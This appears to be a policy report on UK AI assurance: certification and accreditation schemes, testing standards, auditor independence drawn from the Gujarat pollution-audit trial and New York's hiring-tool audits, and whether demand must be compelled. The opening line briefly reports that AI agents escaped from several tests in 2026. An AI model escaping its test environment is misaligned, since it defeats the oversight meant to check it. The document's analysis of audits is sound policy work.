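A firm could pass the July assessment without knowing how to attack a language model. The requirements are still worth having because agents escaped from several tests in 2026. CREST says they are meant to ensure that testers use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way".

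Ten companies, including Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb and JUMPSEC, were the first to receive the July accreditation under CREST's new AI programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. More than 100 firms have also signed CREST's AI Charter, a public commitment to use AI responsibly, not an assessment. A salesperson could truthfully describe a firm in either group as having CREST's backing on AI, so the buyer needs to ask for the name of the scheme.

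CHECK, the National Cyber Security Centre's scheme for penetration testing, is older and more closely tied to government. The NCSC approves companies to test the systems of public bodies and critical national infrastructure. It assesses each company and requires individual testers to prove their skills and hold security clearance. The scheme now uses professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, which the government took as its model for the AI assurance profession.

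CHECK is relevant to the argument about whether to start with individuals or firms because it shows that a mature scheme can assess both. But the NCSC designed it around conventional networks and applications. If a council plans to put a chatbot on its website, a CHECK company would be a good choice to test the servers and login system, but its CHECK status is much weaker evidence that it can make the chatbot reveal a resident's housing records.

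### Are there accredited AI laboratories or inspectors?

UKAS does not appear to have a dedicated accreditation programme for AI testing laboratories or AI inspection bodies. The only AI entry on its list of recent programmes is for management systems. UKAS has used the general standards in other industries for decades, but there is no settled way to apply them to AI.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, requires a laboratory to show that its method measures what it is supposed to, estimate the uncertainty where relevant, and check its performance, for example by comparing results with other laboratories. A laboratory testing AI might run stroke-detection software on a fixed set of brain scans and count the strokes the software missed. Different laboratories should get nearly the same count, so this kind of test is well suited to accreditation.

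Some of this already happens in biometrics, where the products rely heavily on AI even if the accreditation does not mention it. The American laboratory iBeta, for instance, is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 for biometric tests, which include trying to fool face recognition with photographs and masks. UKAS also accredits laboratories for particular tests, so a British laboratory could be accredited to test an AI product under a heading that does not mention AI. The buyer would have to read the laboratory's accreditation schedule to find out.

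ISO/IEC 17020 is the standard for inspection bodies, whose staff examine something and use professional judgement to decide whether it meets requirements. Red-teaming resembles inspection more than laboratory testing, because a skilled tester changes the attack after each response. To accredit red teams as inspectors, UKAS would need evidence that their judgement was reliable. It could have several teams examine the same deliberately flawed chatbot and compare their findings.

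### The technical standards are still catching up

An accredited assessor still needs a sound test method. Standards bodies are writing these methods for AI, but the documents vary a lot in authority and maturity.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Technical specification, published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Still in development in 2025 |
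| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Measuring bias | Technical report, published in 2021 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security of AI models and systems | European Standard since about the start of 2026 |
| prEN 18286 and related drafts | Meeting the requirements of the EU AI Act | prEN 18286 went out for public comment in October 2025 |

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing. Part 2 adapts established software-testing standards to systems whose correct output can be hard to define. Part 7, on red-teaming, could be more useful to buyers of assurance, because red teams' instructions currently vary so much. A shared standard could specify what a team should plan, record and report, though it would not make an unimaginative team better at finding attacks.

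ISO/IEC TR 24027, the document behind BSI's bias measurements, describes ways to measure differences in how a system treats groups of people. The UK government's roadmap suggests developing a certificate based on it, but does not mention that someone would first have to write requirements, because the document is a technical report, which gives information and contains no requirements.

The report leaves open which measure of fairness to use and what result is acceptable, so two firms could follow it carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same lender. If the lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 48% from another, the second group's approval rate is 80% of the first's. An auditor can calculate this reliably, but whether 80% is acceptable depends on the law, the reasons for the gap and the alternatives, and a different measure of fairness may support the opposite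 conclusion.

Standards for AI security are further ahead. The ETSI standard, which grew out of the UK's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, covers a system from design to the disposal of old models and data. It sets requirements that an assessor can check. But it covers only security, so a chatbot could meet every requirement and still give customers bad advice about their debts.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act, but they missed their original deadline of April 2025. Until these standards are final, an assessor who helps a British company prepare for the Act has to work from the legal text and draft standards that may change.

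ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI and decide which risks it will accept, within the standard's process. The AI Act, by contrast, requires a quality management system that makes each high-risk product comply with the law, and CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18286 for that purpose. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will already have many of the right documents, but it should expect to do more to meet the Act's requirement.

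### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who is assessed | By whom | Against what | What the mark does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI management system certificate | A company that builds, sells or uses AI | A certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 | That a particular model is safe, fair or accurate |
| Accreditation for AI management systems | The certification body | UKAS | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | That the body can test a model |
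| PECB Lead Auditor | A person | PECB, with UKAS accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 | PECB's certification scheme | That the person can red-team a system or measure bias |
| Security Testing of AI | A security firm | CREST | CREST's August 2026 standard | That a system the firm tested is secure, or that the firm can assess fairness |
| AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | A security firm | CREST | CREST's July 2026 requirements | That the firm can test AI systems |
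| CHECK | A penetration-testing company and its testers | NCSC | The NCSC's requirements | That the company has particular skill with AI |
| Laboratory accreditation | A testing laboratory | UKAS | ISO/IEC 17025, for named tests | That the laboratory can do other tests, including most AI tests |

### How to read an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

In this invented example, a building society in Nottingham is about to buy a credit-scoring model. The supplier sends a certificate with the following details:

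- **Holder:** the supplier's office in Bristol
- **Scope:** "development and provision of credit-scoring models"
- **Standard:** ISO/IEC 42001:2023
- **Statement of applicability:** version 3
- **Valid:** 12 May 2026 to 11 May 2029
- **Issued by:** a certification body, with the UKAS symbol

The building society should first check in CertCheck that the certificate is still valid. It should also check that the certification body's UKAS schedule includes AI management systems.

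The scope matches the product, which is a good sign, but the certificate names only the Bristol office. If a team in another city trains the models, the auditors may never have examined its work. The building society should ask where each stage takes place.

The statement of applicability is also worth requesting. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version that the auditors used, so the building society can check that it has the right one. The statement might show that the supplier left out a control on training data quality because it buys the data from a credit reference agency. The auditors may have accepted that explanation, but a lender would want to know more about the data.

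If all the checks are satisfactory, the building society has reasonable evidence that the supplier has assigned responsibility for its AI, assesses risks before release, keeps records and corrects mistakes. It can also expect a certification body to return every year. This is useful to a small lender that can't inspect the supplier itself.

The certificate does not show that the credit-scoring model works. The auditors might have sampled a different model. Or they might have examined this one and found that the supplier had tested it for bias, discovered that it rejected too many applicants under 25, and recorded a senior manager's decision to accept the risk. That could be consistent with ISO/IEC 42001, which requires the supplier to assess and manage its risks but sets no maximum error rate or gap between groups.

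The certificate also does not specify a model version, so the supplier could replace the model in June 2026 and keep the same certificate until 2029. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and NABCB's form repeats the general rule that a company may not use a management system mark in any way that suggests its product has passed.

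The building society should ask for test results for the exact version it is buying, including results for different groups of applicants. It should then run the model on several thousand of its own past applications and compare the scores with what happened to the loans. Applicants it turned down will have no repayment record, so this test will reveal less about them.

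## Does payment by the client bias the assessor, and do independent audits change conduct?

Client payment can badly bias an assessor when nobody checks the assessor's work. The best evidence is a randomised trial among polluting factories in India. Auditors hired and paid by the factories often reported false readings. Auditors reported much more honestly when someone else chose, paid and checked them, and the factories then polluted less. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of AI audits. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, but there is still no good way to tell whether the audits have made hiring fairer.

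### How a client can influence an audit

Suppose a lender pays an assurance firm £60,000 to check whether its credit-scoring model treats applicants fairly. The lender chose the firm, can replace it next year, and is considering it for a £400,000 consulting contract. The firm therefore has a financial incentive to report favourably, even if nobody at the lender asks it to.

The pressure can affect the finding, the scope or what reaches the public. The firm might bias the finding by calling a worrying gap between two groups acceptable. The lender might bias the scope by asking the firm to examine mortgages but not credit cards, where it expects trouble. Every number in the report could still be correct. And if the lender publishes its good reports and withholds the bad ones, the public will be misled even though each auditor was honest.

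Rules on auditors' independence mainly protect the auditor's findings, while the client often controls other aspects of the work. Brundage and colleagues observe that frontier developers that share confidential information with outside assessors can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' work.

### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and wastewater pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

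But factories that disclosed their audit fees paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the regulator tested a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years:

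- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

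The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the researchers had the colleges repeat some of those auditors' readings too.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

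The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Attracting better auditors cannot be the whole explanation, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories that did not pay them. The higher fee alone is also a poor explanation, because the average fee rose by only 21,000 rupees, while doing the job properly cost about 26,000 rupees more for an auditor who had not been measuring anything.

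Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The worst polluters made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, and a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

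The dirtiest factories reacted most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off electricity or water at about one in ten of the factories. An honest report could therefore cost a factory a lot of money.

The trial can't show which part of the new arrangement mattered most, because the researchers introduced the parts as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor known for leniency would still win business if factories could choose their auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

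An AI auditor who wins work by being lenient has the same incentive as a pollution auditor in Gujarat. The effect may differ in size, because a large British firm probably has more reputation to lose than a small one selling audits below cost. Checking an AI auditor's work would also be harder. Two people with the same equipment can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar results, but if two red teams find different failures in the same chatbot, one team may just have been luckier. Repeat checks would work best for narrow measurements, such as a lender's approval rates for different ethnic groups or the number of strokes that software misses on a fixed set of scans.

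### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the most direct evidence on compulsory AI audits. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), explains that employers may not use certain automated tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit and the employers give the required notices. Employers must repeat the audit every year and publish a summary.

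The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the employer may be breaking other laws.

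Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers in the law's early months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered.

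An employer with a bad result also had good reason not to publish it. The study put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more. Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers with low ratios may also have decided that the law did not apply to them.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. Eleven auditors had carried them out, and Holistic AI, one of the British specialists, was among the most active. 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, which suggests that auditors were not hiding every bad result.

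The choice of data was often a bigger weakness than the sums:

- Employers may share an audit based on pooled data, so a company can publish one that includes none of its own applicants.
- Some auditors used invented test data. One generated the scores at random, which reveals nothing about the tool.
- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If the missing applicants all belonged to whichever group would make the result look worst, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, 28% could be.

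One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. The auditor may have been too generous, or clients that failed may have kept their reports private, and the published audits don't show which.

The law also leaves the scope vague. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an audit might cover the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or only part of it, and the choice can decide the result. In an invented example, an employer's tool selects 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for office jobs, and the rates are reversed for warehouse jobs. If all four groups of applicants are the same size, the combined selection rates are identical, and the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1 even though the tool favours one group in each job. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed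 its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the possible problems concerned the auditor's independence.

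The city mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer. The agency had not asked to take on this work, and its head at the time told the city council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

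The city fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities.

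New York's experience is evidence against requiring AI audits and leaving the rest to the market. It is weaker evidence about how audits would work with a pass mark, a clear scope and a regulator that reads the reports.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) passed off cheap industrial silicone as medical silicone in its breast implants. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010. The company had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body.

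TÜV Rheinland says in *PIP breast implants* that it never tested the implants. It certified PIP's quality management system, as EU rules required, and PIP deceived it for years. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, French criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, was a victim of the fraud, and the decision became final in 2018.

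Civil courts have ruled on how thoroughly an assessor must investigate. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). France's highest civil court then held that evidence of a possible problem triggers a duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices and check the manufacturer's records of raw materials. Jones Day (2019) summarises the rulings.

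In 2021 a French appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. PIP had bought too little approved gel to fill them all, so some must have contained something else. The court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay damages to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Courts in Germany, Belgium, Italy and Spain dismissed similar claims.

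None of these rulings established that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it, so the case is weak evidence that client payment biases assessors. It is better evidence that the scope of an assessment matters, because even if a regulator had paid the whole bill, PIP could still have fooled an assessor who looked only at the documents PIP provided.

A certificate for an AI management system has much the same weakness. The auditor can do a check like the one on gel purchases, for example by comparing a developer's cloud-computing bills with the training runs it has declared. If the bills are three times what those runs should have cost, the developer needs to explain what else it was paying for.

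Surprise checks are easier for some AI products than for implants. An assessor can open an ordinary account with a bank's chatbot and test it without telling the developer. But defective implants remain as evidence of a manufacturer's cheating, whereas a developer can change an AI product for every customer overnight, so the auditor needs dated records of each version. The EU's 2017 medical device rules, which the PIP case helped to shape, require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. That would be far too infrequent for a chatbot that changes every month.

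### What would reduce the bias, and what would it cost?

| Remedy | What it could prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on consulting for audit clients | Leniency to win other work | Clients lose advice from people who know their systems |
| Disclosure of fees and other ties | Readers trusting a dependent assessor too much | The incentive remains |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Leniency towards a future or former employer | Fewer experts are available |
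| Rotation of assessors | Leniency to keep a long-standing client | Each new assessor has to learn the system |
| Pooled payment, with assessors assigned by an outsider | Clients shopping for a lenient assessor | Someone must run the pool and judge who is suitable |
| Unannounced repeat checks | Careless or false findings | The same work costs money twice |
| An oversight body | Bad assessors staying in business | It needs expert staff and real powers |

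ISO/IEC 42006 bans certifiers from advising the clients they certify, but many bias-testing and red-teaming firms work outside the standard. A complete ban on advisory work could remove most of a small firm's income. A reasonable compromise would let a firm advise one client and audit another, but not do both for the same client within two or three years.

Disclosing how much of an assessor's income comes from the client takes little effort, and the British consortium's voluntary code could require it. A statement that "this client provided 45% of our income last year" would help a reader more than a general promise of independence, though it would not help applicants who never see the report.

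Rotating auditors is a weaker safeguard against bias than it appears. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same factory, but the false readings continued because the next client also preferred a lenient auditor. Rotation could still help an AI audit if the new team notices something the old team had stopped questioning.

Pooled payment addresses the problem more directly. The trial raised its own money for the pool, but a permanent scheme could charge companies a levy. Britain already does something close to this with skilled person's reports, where a financial regulator can choose the assessor and the company pays. Doing this for every AI audit would be slow and expensive, and a random draw might assign an expert in medical imaging to a mortgage model. A regulator could instead draw from a list of firms qualified for each kind of system, and do so only for high-risk systems.

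Repeat checks look like the best value for narrow tests, because every auditor has to worry about them even though few face one. UKAS already watches certification bodies at work, but auditors normally know they are being watched. UKAS would learn more by occasionally having another team redo part of a finished audit.

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of audit quality. The proposal is sensible, but an oversight body that developers help to fund would have its own conflict of interest unless they had no say over its budget or appointments.

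### Evaluators of frontier models depend on more than fees

Evaluators of frontier models have few possible clients, and they need those clients for access as well as income. Even if a charity paid all of an evaluator's costs, a developer could still punish the evaluator by giving it the next model three days before launch instead of three weeks. AISI takes no fees from developers, but it temporarily lost early access to new American models in September 2026 at the White House's request.

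Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. They also say other ways of paying auditors should be "urgently explored". Standard terms seem the most useful of these measures for protecting access. If every contract guaranteed the same testing time and kinds of access, and the right to publish, a developer could not quietly offer its critics worse conditions.

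Cooling-off periods would make hiring difficult in this field, because many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model learned by working for a company that builds one. A two-year ban could leave an evaluation firm without the staff it needs, while a three-month ban might achieve very little. It would be more practical to keep a developer's recent employees off audits of that developer and let them work on other companies' models.

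Random assignment would also need changes. There are only a handful of developers, so evaluators would soon be assigned the same clients again, and a team that excels at cyber attacks may know little about biological weapons. An oversight body could instead choose evaluators from a small panel for each risk and pay them from a levy on developers. The body would also need a legal right of access to the models, or at least a contract that every developer had signed before anyone knew the results. Illinois gives auditors a right to the materials they need but still lets the developer choose and pay them.

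### Can client payment work under supervision?

Companies pay their own financial auditors, and investors still rely on the accounts, so defenders of client payment can reasonably ask why AI should be different. An auditor will resist a client's pressure if a false report would cost it more than losing the client would. Supervisors can fine a financial auditor for a false report or stop it from working, and people who lose money because of the report may be able to sue.

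The Gujarat trial gives this reply some support, because it changed payment and checking together. It also produced tentative evidence about the effect of checking alone. Auditors whom the factories still chose and paid became more accurate after a repeat check at one of their clients, seemingly because they realised they might be caught.

The history of financial auditing is less reassuring. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress created a body in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, and companies continued to pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the American financial regulator supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. Supervision did not end bad audits in Britain either. In 2023 the Financial Reporting Council fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction company that had collapsed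 five years earlier.

Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is consistent with payment biasing the ratings, although the agencies may have differed in other ways.

Client payment could probably work in AI assurance if assessors had agreed criteria, faced repeat checks and risked losing their right to practise, but most do not. A British firm needs no licence to audit a hiring tool, so regulators have no licence to revoke, and the PIP cases show that it is uncertain whether a court will hold an assessor responsible. Until that changes, the comparison with financial auditing gives buyers little reason for confidence.

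### Do AI audits lead to fixes?

New York's yearly audits offer only limited evidence on whether clients fix what auditors find. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024. Almost all the employers in those pairs had kept the same auditor.

Even the matched reports don't show whether audits changed conduct. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and some mixed old and new data. Without a version number for the tool, readers could not tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool or from different applicants. There is also no reliable measure of how the tools performed before the law, so *Null Compliance* concluded that researchers could not know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

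The clearest example of an AI audit followed by fixes had no paying client. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The software often misidentified darker-skinned women as men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, all three companies had released better versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon, which the first study had not named, had an error rate of 31% for the same group.

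The companies might have improved their software anyway, and the researchers had no earlier test of Amazon for comparison. But the timing suggests that public embarrassment helped. Most commercial audits don't create that pressure, because the client decides who reads the report.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed a group of paying clients to see how many of the problems found in their AI audits they fixed. Red-team firms' retest results may provide some of this information, but they are normally confidential. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future audit laws require reports to be collected in one public place, to remain available and to identify the version of each tool. Researchers could then at least check whether this year's audit found the same problem as last year's.

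## Can voluntary demand build the industry, or does it need legal compulsion?

Voluntary demand can probably support a market in cheap certificates and in tests that protect the buyer's own money. It is much less likely to pay for thorough checks that mainly protect other people, such as loan applicants whom a lender's model wrongly rejects. Someone with power over the buyer has to require those checks, whether a large customer, a regulator or Parliament. The best British comparison is Cyber Essentials, a security certificate that suppliers need for some government contracts. Many users got the certificate because of that requirement, but after more than a decade only a small minority of businesses hold it.

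### Why organisations may buy too little assurance

Suppose a lender wants an outside check on its credit-scoring model and gets two quotes, one for £60,000 to rerun several years of applications through the model and one for £15,000 to interview a few staff and read the documents. Both firms call their service an independent AI audit, and nobody at the lender can tell what the extra £45,000 would buy, so it picks the cheaper one. If most customers do the same, the careful firm has to cut corners or close. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars whose faults only the seller knows.

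The quality of an AI audit may be harder to judge than the quality of a car. The owner of a bad car soon finds out, but a lender may never learn what its auditor missed. Some clients will also prefer a shallow audit because it is less likely to find problems.

Even a lender that could recognise a good audit might not buy one. Suppose the £60,000 audit would save the lender £40,000 in complaints and bad decisions, and save wrongly rejected applicants £70,000. The audit is worth £110,000 in total, but the lender would lose £20,000 by buying it. Better-qualified auditors would not change that, because the lender receives none of the applicants' £70,000.

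A trusted qualification or certificate can therefore help buyers recognise good work, but it gives them no reason to pay to protect other people. Some possible sources of demand give buyers a stronger reason to do so than others.

| Source of demand | Why an organisation would pay | Does it take account of harm to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | To win a government contract | Yes, if the contract asks for it |
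| Private contracts | To win or keep a customer | Only harm that worries the customer |
| Insurance | To get cover, or cheaper cover | Only harm that leads to claims |
| Investors | To raise money | Only harm that would lower the company's value |
| Regulators' expectations | To avoid trouble with a supervisor | Yes, within the regulator's remit |
| Statute | To stay within the law | Yes, if the law covers it and someone enforces it |

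### What Cyber Essentials achieved

Cyber Essentials began in 2014 and covers five kinds of basic technical control, such as firewalls and software updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses its own security and a certification body verifies the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Holders must renew every year.

Government contracts have clearly created demand for Cyber Essentials certificates. In a survey of 606 current or former holders for DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), 35% said they first got a certificate mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common reason. Holders also reported that a third of all the contracts they had signed in the previous year required one. The scheme now supports more than 340 certification bodies and 900 assessors.

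Some of the demand then spread to private supply chains. Among holders, 15% required their own suppliers to have the certificate and another 33% were considering it. Holders were also more likely to say they would favour a certified supplier, at 61% compared with 23% of organisations that had never held a certificate. Nearly half said the certificate saved them time on checking a supplier's security. It seems to help buyers who cannot judge security for themselves.

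But overall uptake is low. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than five million that were eligible. Most of those eligible have no employees, so the comparison is a little unfair. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials statistics* counts only businesses with employees, and reports that the 46,245 certificates issued in the year to June 2026 were equal to about 3.3% of their number. The figure is 7.4% for small businesses and 1.4% for the very smallest. The true shares are lower, because one organisation can hold several certificates.

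Surveys suggest higher uptake. In one that Computer Weekly reported, 30% of medium and large businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, up from 23% a year earlier. However, a business can say it follows the scheme without holding a certificate.

Demand for independent testing has been smaller still. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* counted 27,027 certified organisations in the year to May 2023 but only 8,407 certificates for Plus, the independently tested level, so at least two thirds of the organisations had no outside test under the scheme. AI assurance firms that hope to move customers from a cheap entry-level certificate to thorough testing should expect many to buy only the certificate.

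Organisations with Cyber Essentials certificates are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, but this does not prove that certification makes them safer, because those that seek it may already be more careful. Ministers often cite the figure, and in a 2024 speech, the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister presented it as proof that the scheme works. Certificate holders told Pye Tait that they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway, although they may have overestimated their own diligence. The government could test the scheme's effect better if it tracked incidents, but Narayan (2025) told Parliament that the government had no data on whether certified organisations had reported one in the past year.

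The evidence is better for the controls than for the certificate. A 2015 study that DSIT cites found that the five controls dealt with 99% of the internet-reachable vulnerabilities it examined. The evaluation also covered 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, the information security equivalent of ISO/IEC 42001, but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a demand for management certificates such as these may leave simple technical gaps open.

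AI assurance would be harder to spread this way. The five controls in Cyber Essentials suit both a dentist and a defence contractor, and the basic certificate costs a few hundred pounds. AI has no comparable list. A stroke detector and a mortgage model need different tests, and one thorough test can cost more than a small company's whole security budget.

### What moves buyers in defence and security

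*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, by Karner, Knack and colleagues, examines buyers with unusually strong reasons to want assurance. The study, published by a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute with support from Imperial College, draws on 15 interviews with government representatives and companies in 2025. Interviewees wanted assurance because errors could kill people or cause miscarriages of justice, because official policy required it, and because they needed to check whether AI systems could do what their marketing claimed. They turned to outside firms mainly when they lacked the staff, money or facilities to do the work themselves, though some also wanted an independent opinion.

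Demand for assurance can grow without increasing demand for assurance firms, because organisations can build their own teams. The intelligence agencies did this because they adopted AI early, when there were few firms to hire, and they still use outside tools only for specialised tasks. The police had less expertise, so they commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Several interviewees called outside providers "critical" to defence because it also lacked expertise. Firms that are hired to fill a skills gap could lose customers as those customers recruit and train their own staff.

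Written policy helped even though it was not a statute. Interviewees said JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, had been useful in "anchoring and orientating" discussions about assurance, but they wanted more detail. Karner and colleagues recommend that other sectors follow the same sequence, starting with a general requirement to prompt action and then setting precise benchmarks that suppliers can meet.

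Buyers held back partly because some people assumed that any system they bought had already been assured, while others saw assurance as a barrier to innovation. Without certificates for providers, departments struggled to tell which firms were good and often adapted their own processes instead. Firms hesitated to develop services for customers whose projects might end after a pilot. Much of the funding for autonomous systems was not due until 2027, and one interviewee complained that "you can't develop and buy models the same way as tanks". Many providers also concentrated on frontier AI, while their customers needed help with a much wider range of systems.

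Fifteen interviews can identify obstacles but can't show how common they are, and secrecy and security clearances make defence an unusual sector. Still, a commander whose drone fails may lose the drone and the battle, while a lender whose model wrongly rejects an applicant loses one customer. If demand for assurance is patchy where failure harms the buyer so directly, it will probably be weaker where most of the harm falls on other people.

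### Contracts, insurers and investors

Large private customers can do much of what government does. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, quotes an interviewee at a multinational consulting firm that asked a company it worked with to get certified. The process was "very intensive", but afterwards the company could also work with many of the consulting firm's peers. A supplier is more likely to pay for assurance if it can spread the cost over several customers.

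The wealth manager St James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of advisers and reported around 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. This figure may overstate the scheme's effect, because IASME runs the scheme and St James's Place may have improved its security in other ways at the same time. But the example shows that a private company can impose outside testing on a whole network that depends on it.

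Most customers are less demanding. In the survey that Computer Weekly reported, only 28% of businesses had formally assessed any supplier's security in the previous year. Customers that do ask about AI may not get useful answers. In March 2026, techUK held a workshop for buyers and sellers to separate evidence from the marketing language that Wired-Gov said "too often substitutes for it".

An insurer has a more direct interest in good work, because it pays when the system fails. If an insurer expects a lender's model to cause £50,000 of claims a year, and a thorough audit would cut that by 40%, the insurer could reduce the annual premium by up to £20,000 without losing money. That would not cover a £60,000 audit, but it could persuade a lender with other reasons to buy one.

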